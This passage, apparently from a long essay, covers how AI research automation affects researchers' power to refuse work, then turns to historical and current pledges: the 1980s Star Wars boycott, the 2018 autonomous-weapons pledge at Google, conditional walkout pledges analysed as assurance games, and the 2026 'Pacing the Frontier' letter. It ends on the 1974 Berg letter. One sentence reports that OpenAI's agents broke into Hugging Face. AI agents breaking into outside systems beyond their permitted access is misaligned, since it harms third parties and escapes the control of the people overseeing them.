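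### How long refusal can slow automated research

These arguments assume that an objector's replacement would be a person. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that labs regularly report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the labs divide their computing power. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously.

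"Leads" here means the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal July records, and that Claude models investigated each one and rated how automated it was. The 26% share was up from below 1% in February. A company's own model is not an ideal judge of its own contribution, and the tasks that still need people may well be the most important ones. Still, an increase this large in six months is unlikely to come only from rating errors.

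Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives a later figure of 90%, from the company's share filing. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.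 METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

A post by Thomas Kwa of METR, and the discussion of it, help explain why gains in coding don't produce equal gains in research progress. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would let them finish projects only twice as fast.

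How much power this leaves to people who refuse depends on what limits research. If the limit is human judgement, every researcher who leaves slows the lab, perhaps by more than in the past, because each one now directs many agents. If it is computing power, departures may barely slow the lab. Outsiders can't tell which it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

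Human judgement still seems to matter, but it also seems to be getting easier to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as a bottleneck at the company. It also reports an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

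For work that agents can already do, a lab can run more agents instead of raising pay. This works like a very large increase in the elasticity of labor supply. If that elasticity rose to 10, with the elasticity of demand still at 0.5, each departure would reduce total labor by less than 5% of one worker's labor. A staff shortage would give the lab another reason to automate, so refusals could speed up the development that objectors fear most. And if the people who check the agents' work most carefully are the ones who resign, the lab may become less safe without slowing down much.

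Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation extends a short trend a long way, and a persistent bottleneck could easily delay the outcome by years. But if it is roughly right, researchers who want to slow the work by refusing to do it have about a year in which refusing will make much difference. Axios reports that some researchers already worry that automation will reduce their bargaining power, although they seem to be thinking mainly of their pay.

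The researchers who automate AI research therefore have unusual influence over everyone else's ability to refuse. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, left it to rejoin OpenAI and work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Coxon wanted the leading companies to agree on limits to such work for safety reasons. Those limits would also keep the companies dependent for longer on people who can refuse.

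## Pledges not to take part in Star Wars and autonomous weapons research

An employer can usually replace one researcher who refuses to do something, but a pledge of non-participation can make that harder if enough members of a profession sign it. Only eighteen physicists signed one at Göttingen. In 1985 American scientists began pledging by the thousand not to work on missile defence, and from 2018 more than 5,000 people, including some of the best-known names in AI, pledged not to work on weapons that choose their own targets. The autonomous weapons pledge required very little of its signers at Google until April 2026, when the company agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon for any lawful purpose.

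### The petitions at Cornell and Illinois

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to devise a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), is better known as Star Wars. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) points out that such a defence would probably have had to stop thousands of warheads without missing one.

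The SDI organisation wanted universities to take part, and in the autumn of 1984 it set up an office to fund research on campuses and in small businesses. The office soon received about 3,000 inquiries. Science for the People's *Science and the Military* quotes the office's director, James Ionson, as saying, "People go where the bucks are." Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports that Ionson also told university researchers their participation would add "prestige and credibility" to the programme and influence Congress to fund it more generously. The president of MIT answered that his university "will not be so used". In a later interview for Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Ionson called the idea that the office existed partly to win support on campuses "absolute garbage".

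Professors could refuse to lend their names to Star Wars research if the government wanted those as well as their results. In June 1985 Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student at Cornell, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher there, began circulating a petition among the faculty pledging not to take part. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the organisers later merged the two.

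Thomsen reprints the full text of the pledge. The signers said that no defence reliable enough to protect the American population was technically feasible, and that a weaker one would speed up the arms race and endanger existing treaties. They expected SDI money to restrict academic freedom, since officials conceded that they might classify any project that succeeded. They also argued that researchers who took the money, even those who opposed the programme, would lend it their institution's name and make it more politically acceptable. They pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", encouraged others to join them, and hoped to persuade the public and Congress.

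*A Commendable Stand* (The Harvard Crimson, 1985) reported that by October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed at twelve of them. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed by the end of September, Physics Today reported. On 13 May 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had taken the pledge, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By early 1988 Science for the People had counted more than 7,000 signers in the United States and over 12,000 worldwide, including more than 3,000 in Japan.

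Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, thought physicists saw the idea of a foolproof missile shield as an insult to their scientific judgement more than to their morals. This probably made the Star Wars pledge easier to sign. Many signers thought the project would fail, so they had to resist little of the scientific curiosity that had kept people at Los Alamos. Researchers who refuse to build superintelligence, by contrast, usually do so because they think it might work.

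### What signing cost

The physicist Roger Newton agreed that SDI was ill conceived but called the campaign hypocritical. In an April 1986 letter to Physics Today, he argued that a promise not to take SDI money implies that the signer might otherwise have taken it, although many signers worked in fields where this was extremely unlikely. He thought they were pretending to restrain themselves in order to tell others what not to do.

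Weissman and Kogut replied that many signers could well have applied. Kogut was trying to raise money for a compact supercomputer, and Weissman had been a consultant on infrared detectors. They conceded that most signers were unlikely to receive SDI money soon. But they said senior signers had risked annoying the agencies that funded their other work, and nearly all the junior ones had "drastically limited their options in the job market".

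Both claims have some support. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defence, had told a Senate committee that he was not particularly interested in giving the department's money to people who spoke out against its aims, even for basic research. Sweet, who reported this in Physics Today, also found that physics graduates were increasingly complaining that they could not find jobs outside defence. A student who signed therefore gave up more than a tenured professor of cosmology did, although the professor's signature helped the campaign more.

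The boycott was strongest among scientists who had the least SDI work to refuse. Scientists at industrial and national laboratories, who were much closer to the work, did not take the pledge. Their own letter only urged Congress to keep SDI to a scale suitable for exploratory research. According to *Physics Today*, laboratory staff seldom controlled where their funding came from, so for some of them a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. Richard Ruquist did resign, leaving a major SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme publicly. He writes in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job* that the decision profoundly affected his family and career, and that he may have been the first person to leave the defence establishment for this reason.

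### The case against the boycott

A rival group, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, formed in 1986 under Frederick Seitz. About 90 scientists joined, roughly half of them physicists, including John Wheeler and a former director of Los Alamos. They told a Senate subcommittee that it was unscientific to oppose SDI so early in its research, and that defending people from nuclear attack made moral sense. Their moral argument is serious, because existing policy relied on threatening to kill millions of Soviet civilians. But the group was far smaller than the 6,500 on the other side, and Kogut said that few physicists would publicly defend space-based defences, even if they were interested in the money.

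An opinion poll gives a better idea of what physicists thought than either list of names. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it, the kind of research the signers were refusing to do, by 77% to 21%.

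Jack Ruina objected to the campaign's methods, although he too had deep concerns about the goals of SDI. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that academics' careers depend on one another's judgement, since colleagues review their papers and grant applications. That system works if colleagues judge the quality of the research. If they also judge whether its cause is just, a young researcher may avoid a legitimate project for fear of the people who will decide on her next grant.

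Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, replied that political pressure was already coming from the other side, because the administration and Congress decide which research gets funded. He argued that scientists should be free to resist that pressure and to tell other scientists they were doing so. Signing a petition restricts nobody else's freedom, but a head of department who asks a junior colleague why her name is missing may well restrict hers. The opponents of SDI at Cornell seem to have recognised a limit to what they should impose on others. According to a vice-president of the university, some had wanted to ban the research from campus but gave up the idea, he believed because a ban would be unmanageable and set a dangerous precedent.

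### Whether the programme lost talent or legitimacy

The boycott did not keep SDI money out of universities. Science for the People gives the amounts in constant 1982 dollars as $24 million in 1985, $133.4 million in 1986 and $101.3 million in 1987. The 1987 amount was about a quarter lower than in 1986, but still more than four times that of 1985, when the petitions began.

One reason is that SDI needed engineers more than it needed the physicists who were signing. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of the programme, said that very little of its work was basic research and that only a small percentage of technical and engineering people had signed. He was defending his employer, but reports from Cornell, where the boycott began, fit his description. Cornell's director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some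 interest in SDI contracts. One Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals, research he would presumably have wanted to do anyway.

A spokesman for SDI said in October 1987 that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". When a reporter asked whether the programme was having to rely on less capable people, he dismissed the question as hypothetical. The question was reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured the boycott's effect on the quality of recruits. The best physicists in the country might have found the flaws in a design sooner, or suggested a better one. But if the signers were right that a full shield was impossible, their help would only have made the programme fail sooner.

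There is more evidence that SDI lost legitimacy. In Science for the People, Steve Nadis quotes a congressional aide who said that support in Congress had become "very thin", and Senator J. Bennett Johnston, who credited scientists with tearing "the veil of hype" from the programme. However, the magazine opposed military research, and the aide was anonymous. Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that members of the American Mathematical Society later voted, by 57%, against lending SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy". Congress had other reasons for doubt, including a report by Senate staff who interviewed more than 75 people involved in the work and found nothing to justify official claims of breakthroughs. Public opinion hardly changed. In January 1985, 62% of Americans thought such a system could work, and 58% still did in November, after the petition had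 spread.

The pledge probably lost SDI some credibility in Washington but very little labour. The organisers had targeted SDI's credibility from the start, which they could do because Ionson had said he wanted it. A frontier lab that funds its research from investment and sales depends much less on the approval of university professors.

### Google and the weapons pledge of 2018

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including surveillance that violates international norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. Later that year it dropped its bid for a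 $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

The Future of Life Institute launched its Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge that summer. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The signers called for international laws against such weapons and promised that in the meantime they would "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. More than 5,200 people have signed, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist. DeepMind, which Google owned, also signed as an organisation.

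In a 2019 survey, published in 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned more than 500 people who had papers at two leading machine learning conferences. The great majority opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to other military uses, especially logistics. Many of the objectors said that if their own organisation took up such work, they would avoid the project or complain to a superior, and some said they would resign. The researchers gave up nothing by answering this way, and they did so when Google had just backed down over Maven and protest seemed to work.

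Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, but his signature remained on the 2018 pledge. A personal promise should still apply until the signer withdraws it, even if the signer's company changes its policy.

### Alexander Turner and the Pentagon contract

Much of what is known about how the pledge fared inside Google comes from Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who campaigned against the contract and resigned over it. His account is one participant's version, and because he chose not to quote private conversations without permission, it omits much of what the people he criticises may have said or done.

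Turner first objected, in early 2026, to Google's sales to the US immigration authorities. In February the Pentagon gave Anthropic two days to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Turner expected Google to face the same pressure and give in, but managers assured him that it would not.

Turner judged that Google could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but not Jeff Dean, who helps lead its Gemini models and would be extremely hard to replace. He chose to rely on Dean alone because he thought that if several senior people threatened to leave together, the company could offer each of them an enormous bonus to stay, and the others would lose their nerve once a few accepted. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the same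 lines. In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which few executives in his position would have done. The New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures on the brief added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on the company.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, and took it to lunch with Dean. Dean did not take up his suggestion that he should head a review body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner says they never gave him their assessment. He had no more success outside the company. At a conference in Paris, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, told the audience that his association would probably poll its members on whether to support Anthropic, if there was time. The poll never took place, and Turner says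 the association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, gave him several reasons, including that Anthropic had already announced its decision.

In late April the press reported that Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon. It allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust safety filters when the government asks. The contract says the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but it also gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Turner regards the restriction as worthless because it is not binding.

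Turner concludes from these terms that Dean never threatened to leave, and that signers who stayed have broken their promise. The conclusion about Dean is a guess, since he may have argued against the deal in private and lost. Whether staying breaks the pledge depends on what "support" means. A broad reading would include improving a model that the military may put into an autonomous weapon, while a narrow one would require the signer to work on a weapon, or at least know of one. Turner notes that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, which suggests that the company still turned down some weapons work.

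Hassabis said in an interview, though not in reply to Turner, that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. He said Google's principles had not changed, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner answers that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. That is also the main reason to sign a pledge. It is respectable to change one's mind as the world changes, but a signer who has done so should say so, and Turner offers this to his former colleagues as an honest alternative to resigning.

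Turner left without a job at another lab. He knows of one other person who left over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Others may have left without announcing it, and the researchers in the 2019 survey were not a sample of Google's staff. But two known departures are very few compared with the more than 600 Google employees who had just signed a letter asking the chief executive to refuse classified work.

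### What makes a pledge bind

It was clear whether a professor had broken the Star Wars pledge, because she had either applied for money from the SDI organisation or not. She did not need to decide whether her research would end up in a weapon. Signers of the 2018 pledge had to judge for themselves when ordinary work on a general-purpose model became support for a weapon, and people judge such questions leniently when their jobs depend on the answer.

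A promise not to build uncontrolled superintelligence would have the same weakness. Suppose that Nora, the invented researcher who refused to work on a training run, had signed one two years earlier. Her manager would describe the run as the next model, with better safeguards than the last, and she could sincerely wonder whether her promise applied. If she had promised instead not to work on any model meant to design its successors until an outside auditor had approved a plan for stopping it, she would only have to ask what the model was for and whether the auditor had approved the plan. A lab could still evade this promise, but only by misleading her about the model's purpose.

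It also matters what signers give up and when. Graduate students who signed in 1985 immediately narrowed their choice of jobs, which was good evidence that they meant it. The AI researchers who signed in 2018 gave up nothing at the time, and those at Google faced the consequences almost eight years later, when they were more senior and had far more to lose. A pledge that requires no sacrifice to sign will attract many names but reveal little about who will keep it, while very few people will sign one that amounts to a promise to resign, as the laboratory scientists showed. Promises that take effect only if enough others join are one attempt to solve this problem.

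Someone also has to be able to check whether signers are keeping their word. Colleagues in a physics department generally know who pays for whose research. Google's engineers can't normally see what the military does with a model on a classified network, so a signer there might never learn that the condition had been met. Turner's proposal included a neutral auditor to check how the government was using the AI, and a yearly report to AI staff listing every time the company had overruled its review body. Frontier labs keep most details of their training runs secret, so a pledge about superintelligence would need similar measures.

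Finally, someone has to object when a signer breaks the promise. Nobody at Google had that job, and Turner took it on himself. He was one of several hundred research scientists appealing to executives far above him, and he had no recourse if they ignored him. On campuses in the 1980s, colleagues enforced the pledge informally, and the peer pressure that Ruina complained about gave it much of what force it had. AI researchers who want their promises to bind would have to accept some of that pressure, including the risk that it most affects junior people who honestly disagree.

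## Conditional pledges and coordinated work stoppages

A conditional pledge is a promise to stop work that takes effect only if enough other people make the same promise. It appeals to researchers who think that refusing alone would get them fired without slowing the race to build superintelligence, but that refusing together might slow it. Someone can consistently decline to walk out with one colleague but agree to walk out with five hundred, because each person in the larger group risks less and achieves more. A lab can dismiss two people and carry on, but it would struggle to train its next model if it dismissed five hundred researchers.

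Researchers have difficulty finding out who else would walk out. In early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter. They accused officials of pressuring each company by making it worry that its rival was about to yield. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

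### Two labs in an assurance game

Suppose only two labs could build superintelligence, and the researchers at each decide as a group whether to stop. In the table, the first number in each pair is the value of the outcome for Lab A's researchers, and the second is its value for Lab B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Lab B's researchers stop | Lab B's researchers carry on |
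|---|---|---|
| **Lab A's researchers stop** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A's researchers carry on** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Researchers who stop alone get a payoff of 0, because they lose their jobs and still live with the danger. Those who carry on after the other lab has stopped get 3, because they have more money and more time to be careful but would still prefer that nobody built the system.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Lab A's researchers do best to stop if they are sure that Lab B's will stop (4 against 3), and to carry on if they are sure that Lab B's will carry on (2 against 0). If they think the chance that Lab B's researchers will stop is *p*, stopping is worth 4*p* to them on average, and carrying on is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so stopping is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two groups who would both like to stop could therefore keep working for years because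 each puts the other's chance of stopping at 60%.

Changing both 3s to 5s produces a prisoner's dilemma. Lab A's researchers now do better by carrying on, whether Lab B's stop (5 rather than 4) or carry on (2 rather than 0). The same is true of Lab B's, so both groups carry on and get 2 each, although they would each have got 4 if both had stopped.

In the assurance game, a pledge only has to inform people. Once Lab A's researchers know that enough people at Lab B have signed and mean it, they will want to keep the promise too. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would do best to sign, wait for Lab B's researchers to walk out, and then keep working. A pledge would therefore need a penalty for breaking it, and colleagues' contempt might be enough. If a researcher who carried on alone lost two points of payoff through lower standing, the payoff would fall from 5 back to 3, and the prisoner's dilemma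 would become an assurance game.

Axios described the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, because they might all be safer if they slowed down together but any lab that slowed alone would risk defeat. That is also true of an assurance game. The two games differ in whether people at a lab would want to continue if their rivals had already stopped. A company's investors might, because they would have the market to themselves. A researcher who thinks the technology could kill everyone has less reason to continue, though one who expects it to do mostly good might want to. Colleagues at the same lab may therefore be playing different games, and a pledge without penalties will hold only among those who would rather no lab built the technology first.

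### The pledge proposed in May 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, sets out how such a pledge might work. Its author took the idea partly from biologists who had agreed to halt their own research on mirror life, and suggested these steps:

1. Researchers, probably with a university as partner, survey staff at the frontier labs to find out whether there is any version of the pledge they would sign, and what stops them if not.
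2. If enough people are willing, organisers build a secure website. Signers give their real names and prove where they work, but the organisers keep the names secret.
3. The website shows how many people have signed at each lab, without saying which lab is which.
4. Once at least *N* people at every lab have signed, the organisers publish the names, and everyone who signed stops work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months.

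Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out in breach of company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The provisional list of labs was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal does not set values for *N* and *K*. Its author was not in a position to organise the pledge and offered it to anyone who was.

The stoppage can't start until every lab reaches *N* signers, so a single lab with too few can block it. The proposal illustrates the public tallies with 27 signers at one lab, 98 at another and 125 at a third. If *N* were 50, all 250 people would keep working because the first lab was 23 signatures short. But if the organisers dropped that lab from the condition, its researchers could keep working while those at rival labs stopped, and that prospect is what deters people from walking out in the first place.

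The author thought even a failed pledge would be useful, since it would undermine the argument that governments can leave the industry to regulate itself. This seems optimistic, because a low tally might only mean that people feared exposure or had never heard of the website, and companies could cite it as proof that their staff were content.

### How one person can stop a walkout

Suppose each of 100 researchers at a lab will walk out once a certain number of colleagues have left. The first will leave alone, the second needs one colleague to have left, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs all 99 others to have left. When the first researcher leaves, the second follows, then the third, until all 100 have left.

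Suppose that the researcher who needed one colleague to leave first needs two instead. The first person walks out and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to leave. The average number of colleagues people need has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, which no survey would detect, but the walkout has shrunk from 100 people to one. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used much the same example in 1978 to explain why similar crowds can behave very differently. The example also shows that a resignation nobody copies, such as Jacob Coxon's, is weak evidence that colleagues would never leave.

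A conditional pledge can rescue this walkout. If it takes effect at 50 signatures, anyone who needs 49 colleagues or fewer can safely sign, and there are still 50 such people after the change. They leave together, the researcher who needed 50 follows, and eventually the whole lab is out. But a change in a different person's threshold could still stop the walkout. If the person who needed 49 colleagues had needed 51, only 49 people would sign and nobody would leave.

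Organisers could avoid this problem by letting each signer name a number and having the website find the largest group whose conditions would all be met. In both altered versions of the example, that group is the entire lab, since nobody needs more than 99 colleagues. The May proposal uses one *N* for everybody, but its author asked readers whether the condition should take a different form. Real researchers would not be spread out so neatly, and many would not walk out on any terms, but a website that collected their numbers confidentially would at least show how large a walkout was possible.

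### Exposure, dismissal and rivals who keep going

The organisers have to check that signers really work at a frontier lab, or pranksters could trigger a walkout with false names. The obvious way is to email signers at their work addresses, but employers may be able to read those messages, and the proposal's author knew of no risk-free way to check. Some systems for reporting sexual assault keep each report sealed until several people have named the same attacker. A similar system could hide signers' names from the organisers, but it would not prove where anyone worked.

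Once the names are public, a lab can dismiss the people on the list. Some would not have enough savings to go without pay for *K* months. Even those who kept their jobs might find it harder to get the next one. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?*, an older forum post, expected hiring teams to filter out safety-minded applicants if such people became known for slowing a company down. Labs would then employ fewer of the people most likely to sign.

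Foreign researchers in the United States risk their visas as well as their jobs. Someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find another sponsor. According to the proposal, about two-thirds of the leading AI researchers in the country studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India, although some have since become citizens or permanent residents. A sympathetic nonprofit could offer to sponsor those who lost their visas, but it would need real work for all of them at once.

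Staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek might face government scrutiny and penalties worse than losing a job, and they have fewer precedents for this kind of collective action. A pledge without them might still be worthwhile if Western researchers mainly fear one another's companies, but many also fear losing to China.

Labs just behind the leaders cause a similar problem. One reader of the proposal used an index of model capabilities to estimate that the labs least likely to cooperate, such as Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind the leader in May. On that estimate, a year-long stoppage would give them the lead unless their own staff joined in. Researchers who opposed the stoppage could also move to those labs and help them. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* raises this worry about pauses that a company itself chooses. It recommends keeping capabilities staff happy with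 early warning, other projects or even several years of paid time off, none of which people who walked out against their employer's wishes could offer their colleagues.

The author also accepted that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect, as AI automates more of the research.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These would presumably include ways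 for labs and governments to check that others had slowed down.

A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as recruiters and sales staff. Simon Willison reports that the total later reached 1,324. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is too high because some of the Google signatories worked elsewhere in the company. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing, so the same signatures on the May pledge would not have triggered a walkout.

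On the first day, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously, though some may only have wanted to avoid abuse online. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so signing it was probably low-risk for their employees. Presumably many more people would want to hide their names if they were pledging to walk out.

Nobody who signed promised to stop work, then or later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause", as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with support from a third party.

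### A first step or a substitute for refusing

Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped the letter would be a first step. Once people at the various labs and in China could all see that the others wanted to slow down, he wrote beside his signature, "that's when coordination becomes possible". This is the reasoning of the assurance game. Coxon's name is on the July list, and he resigned six weeks later, so at least one person signed before refusing, though he might well have left anyway.

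Colleagues can't tell much from the signatures about who else would stop work, because people signed for such different reasons. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought that pacing development could do more harm than good, but signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.

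For some signatories, the letter may also have been a substitute for refusing to do the work. They could express alarm by asking the government to act while keeping their jobs and continuing the work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, welcomed the letter as progress but thought its mild wording hid the danger. If engineers disagreed in the same way about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have lost many signatures. He is probably right, which suggests that a pledge to stop work would also have attracted far fewer people.

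A person can sign the letter and keep their job without being a hypocrite. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic, and someone who believes that has good reason to ask for an international agreement before giving up a job. But people who would stop under the right conditions could say what those conditions are. The letter did not ask them to, though the survey in the May proposal would have.

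One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and gave the example of OpenAI in November 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Altman. He returned within days. AI researchers can therefore quickly organise a mass threat to quit. But Microsoft had offered OpenAI's staff jobs, and the value of their shares depended largely on Altman's return, whereas people who walked out over superintelligence would be acting against their financial interests.

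### Union action since the letter

No group of researchers at a frontier lab is known to have stopped work over superintelligence since July. Researchers have had some success with persuasion. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also took some credit for OpenAI's greater willingness to work with state legislators, although the company said its policy depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a sign that the company would accept only limited dissent.

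About 14,000 security guards at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies authorised a strike in September (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). The guards work for staffing agencies and complained of unfair labour practices.

The closest thing to collective refusal among researchers is at Google DeepMind in London, where staff began seeking a union in the spring over military contracts and some threatened "research strikes". On 12 November, after talks with the company failed, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes, to order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union officer's complaint that managers treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith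 and listened to employees on both sides.

At the beginning of December, about 1,200 employees were expecting to vote soon. The organisers want a collective agreement letting staff refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Their main concerns are automated killing and surveillance, and many joined because of the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza. But if the clause covered ethical objections in general, a researcher could also use it to refuse a training run she thought nobody could control, without waiting for people at six other labs to do the same.

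## Biologists' voluntary halts on their own research

Biologists have stopped a line of work in many laboratories at once. No group of AI researchers has yet done this, and AI researchers lack several advantages that the biologists had. In 1974 biologists postponed certain experiments that combined genes from different species, and in 2012 they stopped making bird flu more contagious. Since December 2024 many have also argued that nobody should ever build mirror life, meaning cells made from mirror-image molecules.

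### The Berg letter of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the work at a summer workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might spread tumour genes if they got into people. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

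Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made such work much easier. They used an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way, and joined two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass around. Each plasmid gave resistance to a different antibiotic, and *E. coli* copied the combined ring. DNA joined this way is called recombinant DNA. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg saying that the method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists kept phoning him for materials, and he found that some had not thought about the dangers at all.

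After biologists at a 1973 conference raised the alarm, the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to look into it. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

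- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid

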